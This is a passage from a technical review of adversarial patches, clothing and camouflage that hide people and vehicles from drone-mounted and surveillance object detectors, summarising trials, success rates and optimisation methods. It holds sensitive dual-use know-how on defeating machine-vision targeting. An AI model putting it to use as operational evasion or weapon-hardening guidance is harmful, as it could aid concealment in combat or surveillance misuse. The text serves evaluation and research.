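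At 100 metres, a standing person is about 10 pixels tall in the shrunken image, and the finest grid in a standard YOLO model has cells 8 pixels wide. Such a detector will miss many people at that distance whatever they wear. Researchers could easily credit a shirt with hiding someone the detector would have missed anyway, which is another reason to test a control patch.

At 20 metres, every pixel width is five times larger. The print spans 33 pixels in the full image and 11 in the shrunken one, enough for coarse shapes to survive. The face is roughly as wide as the spectacles, so it spans about 12 pixels. Yang and colleagues note that the best face detectors can find faces as small as 6 pixels across, so a program could detect the face, at least before shrinking. But common recognisers expect faces about 112 pixels across. A drone with this camera would have to be very close to someone before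 it could use face recognition, which is what the spectacles are designed to fool.

These distances change with the lens and the software. A lens that covers 20 degrees makes everything span about three times as many pixels, so at 100 metres the print would span 22 pixels and the person 95. However, its narrow field of view makes targets harder to find. Software can also cut a large image into tiles and run the detector on each at full resolution, but that takes several times as much computing, and small drones have little computing power to spare. Both changes help the detector find a person and give it a clearer view of any pattern he is wearing.

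The table also assumes that the person is facing a camera at the same height, but a drone's camera points down. At 30 degrees below the horizontal, an upright print loses about 13 percent of its apparent height. At 60 degrees it loses half, so the shirt print at 100 metres is roughly 7 pixels wide and 3 tall, or 2 by 1 after shrinking. The print also gets narrower if the wearer turns sideways. Nguyen and colleagues say the main drawback of patch designs in general is that they work when they face the camera, but from other angles the camera may capture only part of a badly distorted pattern.

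A steep camera angle weakens face designs the most. The brow and hair begin to cover the spectacles, a hat brim hides them completely, and a sticker on the front of a hat tilts out of sight. From directly overhead, the image shows hair or the crown of a hat, the shoulders, and perhaps the tips of the shoes, so neither the spectacles nor the print on the chest is visible.

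## Printed and worn patterns tested on person detectors

Printed patterns can hide people from a person detector if the designer has full access to the model and the wearer stays within a few metres of the camera. In the best physical trials, the detector missed the wearer in most frames. But many patterns stopped working when the wearer took a few steps back, put both hands in front of the print or went outdoors. Except where noted, these trials tested each pattern on the same detector it was optimised against.

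### A sheet of cardboard

In 2019, Thys and his colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium made a 40 cm cardboard patch to hide people from the object detector YOLOv2. Earlier attacks on detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and nearly the same colours. People vary far more in build, clothing and posture, so the Leuven team optimised the patch using photographs of many pedestrians.

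"Fooling automated surveillance cameras: adversarial patches to attack person detection" (2019) first tests patches by pasting them into photographs of people whom YOLOv2 had detected without a patch. With a square of random noise, the detector still found 87 percent of them. It found 78 percent with a patch optimised to lower only the "person" score, 39 percent with one that lowered the product of objectness and class score, and 26 percent with one that lowered objectness alone. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for 13 points of the largest drop, which was 74 points, and the optimisation accounts for about 61.

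The "person" score was a poor target because the detector tended to switch to another label. One pattern came to resemble a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 apparently labeled it as one. Lowering the objectness score instead removes the bounding box.

The team then printed the patch and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked "quite well" as long as the holder kept it in the right position. They gave no success rate, distance or number of frames, so the only figures on the printed patch's performance come from later tests by other researchers.

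### Folds in the cloth

Unlike flat cardboard, a shirt creases and stretches as its wearer walks. When Xu and colleagues printed the Leuven pattern on a T-shirt, its success rate against YOLOv2 was only 18 percent. Their own shirt reached 57 percent, down from 74 percent in digital tests.

They had included the movement of the cloth in the optimisation. To measure it, they filmed a person in a shirt printed with a checkerboard and matched the corners of the squares from one frame to another. They then fitted a formula, known as a thin plate spline, for how far each point of the print had moved:

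$$\Delta(u,v)=a_0+a_1u+a_2v+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U(r_i),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

Here *u* and *v* are the point's coordinates, *r_i* is its distance from the *i*-th of *n* checkerboard corners, and Δ is its movement in one direction. A second formula of the same form gives the movement in the other direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole print evenly. The sum adds local bends around the corners, which distinguish a fold from a simple tilt. The coefficients *a* and *c* are chosen so that the formulas map the corners in one frame onto those in the other. During optimisation, the computer bent the pattern in these ways before passing it to the detector. Shirts designed without this step had low success rates.

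In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) also tested printed posters and clothes. They optimised their patterns to suppress the objectness scores of several detectors, separately and in groups.

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), an early garment study, modelled wrinkles, body curvature, viewing angle and partial covering. It reports a success rate of 87 percent against YOLOv2 in digital tests. In physical tests, the rate was "up to" 100 percent when the wearer was still and 77 percent in motion. This seems to be an exception to the usual gap between digital and physical results, but "up to" describes the best case, so the figures don't show that the real garment generally outperformed the digital one.

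### Patterns that work from the side

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) designed a repeating texture for clothing, any piece of which was meant to fool a detector on its own. Whichever part of the garment faced the camera could then hide the wearer, even if they turned away.

During optimisation, the computer treats the pattern as if its left edge joined its right edge and its top joined its bottom. It then cuts out a piece at a random position and tests it against the detector. The finished pattern has no fixed centre and repeats across a roll of fabric without a break. A tailor then makes the clothes from the printed cloth, as *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes. Later designers optimised whole garments on 3D models of clothed people.

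In *DePatch*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several of these designs in the same digital test. When they cut each pattern at random positions, YOLOv2's average precision (AP) was 96 out of 100 with random noise, 82 with the Leuven patch and 37 with the repeating texture. The Leuven patch lost most of its effect because the optimisation had always used it whole.

### When a hand covers the pattern

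The same weakness appears when something covers part of a patch. Under simulated changes of lighting and rotation, Cheng and colleagues measured an AP of 33 with the Leuven patch. Also hiding 10 percent of the patch raised AP to 51, and hiding 30 percent raised it to 75. They attribute this to "self-coupling", meaning that the computer optimises all parts of the pattern together, so each part comes to depend on the others.

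To fix this, they erased random blocks of the pattern while optimising it. The person's ordinary clothes showed through the erased blocks, and the remaining blocks had to work without the missing ones. With 10 percent of the resulting patch hidden, AP rose only from 20 to 22. With 30 percent hidden, it rose to 46, so the patch still lost much of its effect.

They then tested the designs on three volunteers of different ages and heights, who wore posters on the front of their T-shirts or complete patterned clothes. The team took 36 frames from each video, for 108 images per condition. Each frame was one trial, and the attack succeeded if YOLOv2's confidence was below 0.5 or its box fitted the person badly. The table gives success rates in percent.

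| Pattern | 1.5 m | 3 m | 4.5 m | Both hands in front | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys, poster | 12 | 59 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Xu, poster | 22 | 67 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Hu and colleagues, poster | 56 | 81 | 17 | 29 | 36 |
| Cheng and colleagues, poster | 70 | 90 | 83 | 81 | 57 |
| Hu and colleagues, clothes | 78 | 100 | 33 | 55 | 63 |
| Cheng and colleagues, clothes | 100 | 100 | 86 | 86 | 69 |

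The physical test had no random-noise poster as a control, but the Leuven poster's failures partly make up for that. At 4.5 metres it never hid its wearer, so a poster of that size on the chest was not enough by itself. The newer poster's 83 percent success rate at the same distance must therefore come mostly from its pattern.

Full clothing raised the repeating texture's success rate from 17 to 33 percent at 4.5 metres. When the team filmed the wearers from all around, the texture succeeded in 81 percent of frames and the newer clothes in 96 percent. These rates are high, but the sample was only three people, and frames from the same video resemble each other.

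Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their pattern sometimes made YOLOv2 draw a "person" box in the wrong place, and they count such frames as successes. But that box would still alert a surveillance operator, and it would still give a weapon searching for people a detection, perhaps one that covers somebody standing nearby.

### Why real cloth does worse than a digital image

A strong digital result is a poor guide to how well a pattern will work when printed. In Cheng and colleagues' digital test without simulated distortions, the Leuven patch was the strongest of three patterns, with an AP of 19, compared with 26 for the repeating texture and 55 for Xu's pattern. On posters, both of the other patterns beat the Leuven patch at all three distances.

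That comparison is flawed because Cheng and colleagues copied Xu's pattern from the illustrations in the T-shirt paper. Xu's team had optimised the original on private video. Cheng's team copied Wu and colleagues' pattern in the same way, and it lowered AP only to 57. Neither figure fairly measures how well the original design could work.

Printing causes some of the gap by changing the pattern's colours. Many designers only penalise unprintable colours, but Xu's team measured how digital colours came out in print. They fitted a formula to the results and applied it to the pattern throughout the optimisation, so the detector always received an estimate of the printed colours.

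Lighting changes those colours again. A red patch looks different in sunlight, in shade and under a street lamp, and a fold can put half of it in shadow. This may be why even the most robust poster in the table fell to 57 percent outdoors.

The camera also changes how the pattern appears. In most colour cameras, each point on the sensor measures only red, green or blue light, and a processing chip estimates the other two. The chip also corrects the colour balance, removes noise, sharpens edges, adjusts contrast and usually compresses the result. Manufacturers tune these steps differently, so two cameras can produce different images of the same shirt, and someone who knows every weight in the detector may still not know what image it will receive.

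JPEG compression alone can weaken a patch's effect without eliminating it. When Cheng and colleagues compressed their digital images, YOLOv2's AP under attack rose from 18 to 27.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues designed a "camera-agnostic" patch, meant to keep its effect when the camera changes. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with other patches digitally, by pasting them into existing photographs. Wei's patch lowered YOLOv2's mean average precision to 3.3 out of 100, compared with 5.7 for the Leuven patch. Because the pasted patches were never photographed themselves, the comparison cannot show whether Wei's patch works better across different cameras.

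Yan and colleagues' own patch had a digital score of 0.9 against YOLOv2 and 7.0 against the much newer YOLOv9. For the physical test, they printed it 24 cm wide and placed the wearer 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either face-on or turned 30 degrees to one side. They ran 20 trials for each combination and report high success rates, with the best results face-on and at the two longer distances. They call 1.5 metres "far-range", but most surveillance cameras usually view people from farther away, and drones from farther still.

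### Cameras mounted above pedestrians

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) mounted a camera on a pole, 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, which gave a view a little closer to a drone's. Outdoors, the camera looked down at angles from about 10 to 45 degrees at a wearer 5 to 30 metres away. The patterned clothes covered roughly 85 percent of the body.

The confidence of YOLOv5n, a small version of YOLOv5, fell below 0.5 in 392 of 525 real images of people wearing the clothes, or about 75 percent. Its mean confidence fell from 84 to 39 percent. The paper's abstract gives a success rate of almost 90 percent in simulation, but that figure is for YOLOv2. The closest digital figure for YOLOv5n is also 90 percent, which suggests a gap of about 15 points between simulated and real clothes.

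In the simulation, plain white, plain grey and random control patterns on rendered people had success rates of 13 to 17 percent against YOLOv2, so most of the simulated effect came from optimising the pattern. The researchers did not repeat these controls with real garments.

They also filmed ten videos, half indoors and half outdoors, of the wearer performing six kinds of movement. The next table shows how often, in percent, the detector still found the person.

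| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hu and colleagues | 8 | 22 | 61 | 53 | 49 | 17 |
| Huang and colleagues | 9 | 18 | 29 | 36 | 16 | 8 |

The two designs were equally good at hiding someone who stood still, but the older one lost much more of its effect when the wearer moved. Huang and colleagues say that moving limbs cover the pattern and expose parts of the body that carry none. That could explain the result for walking, but it should make runners at least as hard to hide, and the detector found them less than half as often as walkers. The comparison may also favour the newer design. In their digital tests, the researchers used the older patterns as originally published, made for YOLOv2. If they did the same here, they tested Hu and colleagues' texture on a detector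 it was not made for.

Unlike in Cheng and colleagues' trial, detection generally got worse as the wearer walked from 5 to 30 metres away. Clothes that cover most of the body still present a large pattern at that distance, and a distant person is harder to recognise whatever they wear. In poor light, detectors lost 2 to 5 metres of reliable range even when the person wore ordinary clothes.

Huang and colleagues tested steeper viewing angles only in simulation. At 10 metres, their clothes had a success rate near 100 percent from level to 60 degrees downward. Between 80 and 90 degrees the rate dropped to 57 percent because the head and shoulders hid much of the torso. Some patterns that are more uniform across the garment stayed above 75 percent.

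A second simulator produced much weaker results. With the camera fixed at 60 degrees and 8 to 12 metres away, versions of the clothes optimised against five different detectors succeeded in 29 to 46 percent of cases on a sunny day. At night the rates rose to between 54 and 79 percent, but this was partly due to darkness, since the detector also missed 31 percent of people in ordinary clothes.

The simulated and real tests also gave different results from behind. In simulation, the clothes kept a success rate of at least 95 percent, but in the real trials at 3 metres the rate fell close to zero from a few rear directions for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3. The views were not identical, because the simulation tilted the camera over the person while the real trial turned the person around. Even so, the steep-angle results need a physical test before anyone relies on them.

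### Camouflage colours and changed backgrounds

Most of these patterns are garish, a drawback for soldiers who also have to hide from people. Researchers at Fraunhofer IOSB, a German institute, tried to make a pattern that resembles ordinary military camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), which they presented at a military conference in May, describes tests done entirely in simulation.

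A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of seed points, with each place belonging to its nearest seed. Every cell takes one colour from a fixed palette, and the result looks like the angular "splinter" camouflage that some armies use. The optimisation moves the seeds and leaves the colours alone. To calculate which way to move them, it blends colours slightly at the borders:

$$f(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(p)\,c_i,\qquad w_i(p)=\frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

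Here *f(p)* is the colour at point *p*, *c_i* is the colour of seed *i*, and *d_i(p)* is the distance from the point to that seed. The weight *w_i* is largest for the nearest seed, and a smaller *τ* makes the borders sharper. If the borders were perfectly sharp, moving a seed slightly would leave almost every pixel unchanged, so the computer would have no gradient for adjusting the seed's position.

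The target was YOLOv10, and each control was a random Voronoi pattern in the same colours. The detector was scored from 0 to 1 using a strict form of average precision (AP) that also penalises poorly fitting boxes. Ordinary square patches pasted onto people in photographs had a very small effect, lowering AP from 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.42.

The results changed when the pattern filled the clothes of computer-rendered people, with AP between 0.59 and 0.70 for random patterns and between 0.26 and 0.29 for optimised ones. Coverage was only part of the reason, since patterns optimised as square patches lowered AP by no more than 0.08 when the researchers put them on the clothes.

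They then cut the rendered people out and placed them on new backgrounds. The largest drop in AP was 0.51, from 0.89 to 0.38, for a palette of night colours. On the original backgrounds, the same palette took AP from 0.70 to 0.26, a drop the researchers calculated as 0.43. The drop was larger on the new backgrounds because the control score was higher, not because the attack was stronger. Cutting people out probably raised the control score by leaving edges that made them easier to detect. Under attack, the detector scored higher on the new backgrounds than on the original ones, and it lost a slightly smaller share of its control score, 57 percent compared with 61 percent. The test shows that the patterns did not depend on the scenery used to make them.

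The optimised patterns depended heavily on their colours. When the researchers kept the shapes but swapped in another palette, they did no better than random patterns. Changing a single colour did less harm, altering AP by up to 0.17. Real uniforms fade, get muddy and look different at dusk, so colour could be a serious problem for a printed version. The researchers make no claim about physical performance and leave printing and colour calibration to future work.

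### Range, angle and training data

Huang and colleagues tested at distances of up to 30 metres. With their wide lens, a standing adult at 30 metres looks about as tall as one at 50 metres with the hypothetical drone camera described earlier. The Ukrainian drone that reporters watched near Kyiv can take over the steering from 500 metres away. A drone flying at 100 km/h crosses the last 30 metres in about a second, and has normally chosen its target by then. The trials are more relevant to a drone that searches for people slowly and at low altitude, although the camera in the trials was only 5 metres up and did not move.

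The Russian V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, but Huang and colleagues tested a public version trained on everyday photographs, not one retrained on combat footage. The trials show that public detectors have this weakness and that real clothing can exploit it at short range. They did not test a retrained military model, which could be much less vulnerable to the same clothes or nearly as vulnerable as the public version.

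## Patches on vehicles, aircraft and ships seen from above or at long range

Printed patches can greatly lower a detector's confidence when it detects a full-size car from 40 or 60 metres up, at least when the patch designer has full access to the detector and photographs of the place. In a desert trial at about 120 metres, researchers found no frame in which their patches worked. Most experiments on tanks, ships and aircraft altered only digital images.

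A car roof avoids some of the problems of clothing because it is flat, doesn't crease, and has room for a pattern more than a metre long. But an overhead camera is usually farther away than the cameras in the clothing trials, and it may not look straight down at the roof.

### Cars on a street and in a car park

The most detailed full-size trial comes from the University of Adelaide. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, retrained YOLOv3 on about 20,000 overhead pictures of cars and used it as a white-box target. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

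Like the Leuven team, they optimised the pattern to lower the highest objectness score in the image, with penalties for unprintable colours and fine speckle. One design was a roof patch the size of an A0 poster (1,189 by 841 mm). The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres by 20 cm, placed on the ground around the car so that a driver could park inside the pattern. They optimised each patch on photographs of the street or car park where they later tested it, which gave them a large advantage.

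In their example images from the car park, cars without patches scored above 0.9 for objectness, and two cars with roof patches scored 0.315 and 0.396. On the street, the ground strips lowered one car's score from 0.914 to 0.288. All three scores with patches are below 0.5, a common threshold for reporting a detection.

The averages over whole videos are more mixed. The team divided a car's mean score with the patch by its mean score without it:

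$$\text{OSR}=\frac{\tilde{s}}{s}$$

Here *s̃* is the car's objectness averaged over the frames with a patch, and *s* is the average over the frames without one. An objectness score ratio (OSR) of 0.25 means the car kept a quarter of its usual score, so a lower ratio means a more effective patch.

| Place | Car | Pattern | Light | Motion | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.343 |
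| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.251 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.255 |
| Street, 40 m | Grey | Ground strips | Sun | Parked | 0.429 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.286 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.285 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.197 |
| Street, 40 m | White | Ground strips | Sun | Parked | 0.748 |
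| Car park, 60 m | Grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.509 |
| Car park, 60 m | Blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.208 |
| Car park, 60 m | White | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.746 |

On the street, the roof patch worked in every condition. Movement weakened it somewhat on the grey car, and shade made little difference except on the white car, where it made the patch more effective. From 60 metres, the same two cars kept two to three times as much of their score as they did on the street. Height may be the reason, but the camera, background and patch also differed.

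If the white car in the car park scored 0.9 without a patch, it still averaged about 0.67 with one, enough for a detection at the usual threshold. An average also doesn't show how the score varies between frames. A mean of 0.45 could be a steady 0.45, or 0.9 in half the frames and zero in the rest, and the second pattern would give a weapon plenty of detections.

Du and colleagues tested random patches as a control only in digital images, not in print. In the digital street images, a random roof patch lowered the average car's objectness score by 29 percent and an optimised one lowered it by 71 percent. In the digital car park images, the figures were 51 and 88 percent. The printed optimised patches in the car park lowered the grey car's score by 49 percent and the white car's by 25 percent, no more than the random patch did digitally. Only the blue car, which was in the shade, clearly lost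 more, at 79 percent, and its score was visibly lower than the others' to begin with. Comparing printed patches with digital ones is imperfect, but on that comparison most of the evidence that optimisation helped at 60 metres comes from the blue car.

### How much of the loss comes from covering the car

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran a similar digital experiment with a retrained YOLOv3, the same patch dimensions and the same kinds of scene. They reported an mAP of 56.2 out of 100 without a pattern. The table gives the scores with a pattern.

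| Pattern | Random | Optimised |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Strips on two sides of the car | 39.7 | 10.9 |

The optimised roof patch lowered the detector's mAP by 50 points and a random one lowered it by 36, so by this measure most of the loss comes from covering the roof with any busy pattern. Woo and Lee, however, conclude that the optimised patterns, not occlusion, are mainly responsible. Their objectness figures support them, since the random roof patch lowered the average score by 29 percent and the optimised one by 73 percent. False alarms and badly fitting boxes also lower mAP, so a random patch might lower it a lot while the detector still finds most of the cars.

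The choice of measure also affects the finding about weather. Both teams found that adding simulated rain, snow and fog during optimisation made the patches worse at lowering objectness. But Woo and Lee's own mAP figures show the opposite in all six comparisons, so their advice that weather simulation is unnecessary seems premature.

Smoothness had a large effect. Ground strips optimised with no penalty for speckle lowered objectness by 33 percent, compared with about 80 percent for a moderate penalty and 47 percent for a very heavy one. Nobody printed these strips, so printing can't explain why the speckled ones did worse. The likely reason is that the software shrinks the strips to a few pixels wide when it pastes them into an aerial image, which averages the speckle away. A very heavy penalty leaves the strips almost a single colour.

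Woo and Lee also present physical results, but these come from Du and colleagues' trial, so the two papers provide one set of evidence from real cars. The caption of Woo and Lee's physical table cites Du and colleagues, all eleven ratios in the table are identical to Du's, and each frame total (5,225 and 2,126) is the sum of Du's frames with and without patches.

### Patterns on the ground

In digital images, strips around the car lowered objectness more than a roof patch did. On the real street, the roof patch lowered it more, and the white car kept three quarters of its score with the strips around it. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof patch moves with the car, whereas a pattern on the ground depends on its exact position relative to the car. Their explanation is plausible, but the physical comparison covers only two parked cars in sunlight.

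Ground patterns can work because a detector uses an object's surroundings as well as the object. In Woo and Lee's test, even random strips that left the car uncovered halved mAP. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports that Lian and colleagues also showed that a background patch can suppress detection of a target it doesn't touch. But a ground pattern protects a vehicle only while the vehicle is parked beside it.

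### A Jeep in the desert

The clearest negative result comes from *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They hired a drone photographer to film a full-size Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property in California. They fixed 1.2-metre square patches to the roof, laid others along the route, and collected 22 videos, mostly from about 120 metres up. The Jeep threw up dust, passed under trees and reflected glare from the sun.

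The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN, an older detector. One had been trained only on everyday photographs. The team had retrained the other three on satellite pictures, pictures of cars taken from aircraft, and drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. They ran all four on every image, so the trial included both white-box and black-box attacks.

They used Lee and Kolter's method, which raises the detector's total error rather than hiding a particular object. It tends to fill the patch with false detections and sometimes suppresses real ones nearby. The attack was very effective digitally. Pasting a large patch into the picture cut the Humvee detector's mAP from 0.71 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a random patch of the same size left it at 0.71.

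This didn't mean that the Humvee had disappeared, because the detector's average recall, the share of real vehicles it finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. Almost all the damage to mAP must have come from false alarms, as with the face detector that Okano and colleagues flooded with them. The detector trained on aircraft pictures did lose the cars. Its recall fell from 0.62 to 0.01 with the large optimised patch, and to 0.38 with a random one.

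None of this carried over to the desert, where Hartnett and colleagues could not identify one frame in which a printed patch worked as intended, either by creating false detections or by hiding the Jeep. Changing the patch size, paper or detector made no difference. When they then photographed the patches up close with a phone, the detector found false objects in the images, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. Patches pasted digitally into the desert footage also worked.

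The team suspects that scale was the main cause. Each pixel in the satellite pictures covers 30 cm of ground, so a digital patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres wide. The printed patch was 40 times smaller in each direction. In a separate digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size removed its effect. The researchers also optimised one patch at sizes from half to double, but saw no improvement. They used none of the other random transformations that designers normally use to prepare a patch for the physical world.

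The detectors were also not very good. The satellite version had an mAP of 0.05 on its own test pictures, compared with 0.28 for the winner of the competition the pictures came from. In the desert, it classified the Jeep as a haul truck, a truck or a building. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they do not claim that every physical attack on an overhead detector would fail. But the trial cannot support their broader conclusion that such attacks don't seem to pose an immediate threat to safety-critical systems. It does show that a patch optimised at the wrong scale can fail completely. Du and colleagues pasted their patches into the training images at roughly their real size, which may be the most important difference between the two trials.

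The team also argues that a patch should beat ordinary camouflage and decoys before anyone treats it as a serious threat. Neither they nor Du and colleagues ran that comparison, though a plain tarpaulin would have been a useful control in both trials.

### Tanks, aircraft and ships in digital images

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of the Dutch research organisation TNO trained YOLOv3 on real footage of military vehicles at distances at which weapons might engage them, then attacked the trained model. The videos show nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 fighting vehicle, a self-propelled gun and two civilian cars, driving in circles 1,000 to 4,500 metres from the camera.

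The attack was entirely digital and did not use a patch on a vehicle. The researchers computed a faint pattern *n* and added it to the whole frame *x*:

$$x'=x+n,\qquad \lVert n\rVert_\infty\le \tfrac{8}{255}$$

The condition limits the change in any pixel to about 3 percent of the full brightness range, which is hard for an operator to notice. A pattern optimised only on vehicles at 1,500 metres lowered the detector's mAP by a median of more than 95 percent at the other distances. Another pattern, optimised on the BMP-2 and one civilian car, had the same effect on the other seven vehicles.

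Van Lier and colleagues show that a detector trained on military vehicles can be very fragile, but they provide little evidence of what a pattern on the vehicle's surface could do at ranges such as 4 km. Paint on a vehicle shrinks in the image as the distance grows, while the digital overlay keeps its full resolution, covers the background as well, and becomes larger relative to the vehicle. To use the overlay, an attacker would need access to the camera or its data stream, for example through a software update or during maintenance.

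Aircraft pose a different size problem because a transport plane can be several times as long as a fighter. According to Shrestha and colleagues, Lu and colleagues found that in satellite images a patch small enough to leave a small aircraft visible was too small to affect a large one, so they scaled the patch to each target. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), Lian and colleagues wrote that existing methods produced weak patches, took too long and accounted poorly for physical conditions, and they proposed patches that adapt to those conditions. They later argued that physical trials by different teams are rarely comparable because nobody can hold outdoor conditions constant.

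In a digital test, researchers at FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, added patterns to the hulls and superstructures in pictures of frigates, causing a classifier to misclassify the warships as civilian vessels. The effect weakened when they degraded the patterns. Using such patterns on real warships would raise legal problems, because the law of naval warfare limits how far a warship may pose as a protected vessel.

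Most of these patterns would be obvious to a human observer. In 2022, Chris Wise and Jo Plested tried to make patches less noticeable by limiting how much their colours stood out against aircraft and other military equipment, again in digital images. Deng and colleagues made an aerial patch that looks like rust. Such restrictions reduce the range of patterns the optimisation can produce. In one of Shrestha's simulations, an unrestricted patch succeeded against 4.2 percent of vehicles, while a patch limited to printable colours and coarse detail, and made to resemble an ordinary cargo marking, succeeded against 0.1 percent.

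### Printable colours and die-cast cars

Shrestha and colleagues also printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed colours were about 46 percent less saturated than requested. They then optimised two sets of patches with identical settings, except that one set could use an idealised range of colours and the other only those the printer had produced.

The tests used a simulated city and three vehicles that had played no part in optimising the patches. Each patch was a 2-metre square on a flat upper surface. The models attacked included four detectors and several segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. A trial counted only if the model detected the vehicle without a patch, and the attack succeeded if the model missed the vehicle once the patch was added.

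Limiting the colours made the patches more effective against three of six ordinary segmentation models and less effective against two of the four detectors. The researchers suspected that duller or fewer colours might explain the improvement, but tests with eleven further patches ruled out both ideas. The particular hues seemed to matter, but the researchers could not establish why.

None of the patches worked often, which is a more important result for a weapon that relies on a detector. The patches succeeded in 3 to 7 percent of trials against the four detectors, while an unoptimised cargo marking of the same size succeeded in 1 to 5 percent. Optimisation never added more than 2.6 percentage points, even against the detector used to make the patches.

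The segmentation models were more vulnerable, but the measured benefit of optimising the patch depended on the control. Against one of them, SegFormer-B0, an optimised patch in printable colours succeeded in 12.7 percent of trials, compared with 0.1 percent for the unoptimised cargo marking and 8.2 percent for a plain grey square. On a box truck with a featureless roof, however, the grey square usually helped the model to outline the vehicle.

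One experiment suggests that a reusable pattern is much weaker than a custom one because it has to work on every vehicle, from every height. A pattern optimised for a single image, with no limits on colour, erased 47 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. The reusable pattern erased 6.5 percent of them in the same images. Someone painting a truck has to use a reusable pattern, because the paint cannot change for every frame of a drone's video.

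The physical part of the study used printed patches on two die-cast model vehicles. Because a small object close to a camera looks the same size as a large one far away, the team could imitate heights of roughly 20 to 50 metres. They took 21 usable pairs of photographs in that range, with and without the patch, and the detector found the vehicle every time. When there are no successes in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the true success rate is

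$$p_{\max}=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

Here *α* is the accepted chance of error, set at 5 percent. With *n* = 21, the limit is 13.3 percent, so a patch with a higher success rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of failing 21 times in a row. The corresponding rate in simulation was 12.1 percent, so it's unclear from the test whether the patch stopped working when the team printed it or was always this weak.

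Even 13.3 percent may be too low an upper limit, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the formula gives 35 percent. The only success came from a closer view that the team had excluded from the range. The team also warns against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors, where paint, sunlight and camera movement would differ.

Shrestha and colleagues write that two independent studies, Hartnett's and Woo and Lee's, are consistent with their result. Hartnett's is, but Woo and Lee's physical figures come from Du and colleagues, who reported that the patches worked.

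### Height, angle, shadow and size

The number of pixels each pattern occupies helps explain why these trials disagree. The next table uses the same hypothetical camera as before, with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, now pointing straight down. The second figure in each cell is for the image after the software shrinks it to 640 pixels across.

| Height | Du's roof patch, length | Du's ground strip, width | Car 4.5 m long |
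|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 49 / 16 | 8 / 2.8 | 187 / 62 |
| 60 m | 33 / 11 | 5.5 / 1.8 | 125 / 42 |
| 120 m | 16 / 5.5 | 2.8 / 0.9 | 62 / 21 |
| 300 m | 6.6 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 0.4 | 25 / 8 |

At 120 metres, roughly the height of the desert trial, the roof patch spans only five or six pixels in the shrunken image, while the car spans 21. The detector can therefore still find the car at heights where the pattern is too small to make out. A ground strip disappears at even lower heights, which might be another reason strips did better in digital images than on the street.

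Shrestha and colleagues express the same limit as the number of squares in the printed pattern that fall within one image pixel:

$$\rho=\frac{R\,g}{s}$$

*R* is the number of squares along one side of the pattern, *s* is the length of that side in metres, and *g* is the width of ground, in metres, that one pixel covers. The team's pattern had 256 squares along a 2-metre side, and each pixel covered 5.6 cm, so *ρ* = *Rg/s* was about 7. The camera would merge each block of about seven by seven squares into one colour, leaving the model an image of the pattern only 36 pixels wide. The team therefore blurred the pattern by a matching amount during optimisation. Doubling the camera's height doubles *g*, and therefore *ρ*.

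In one simulation, the success rate of patches against the segmentation model SegFormer-B0, viewed from nearly overhead, fell from 69 percent at heights below 30 metres to less than 4 percent above 50 metres. Success rates against detectors were too low to show a clear trend. Den Hollander and colleagues, who tested digital patches against an aerial vehicle detector in 2020, also found that patches lost their effect as distance grew.

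A camera that looks at an angle sees less of a roof patch for two reasons. The patch tilts away from it, and at the same height the line of sight is longer. If *θ* is the angle between the line of sight and the vertical, and *n*₀ is the number of pixels that the patch's side spans from directly overhead, then near the centre of the image

$$n_{\text{across}}\approx n_0\cos\theta,\qquad n_{\text{deep}}\approx n_0\cos^2\theta$$

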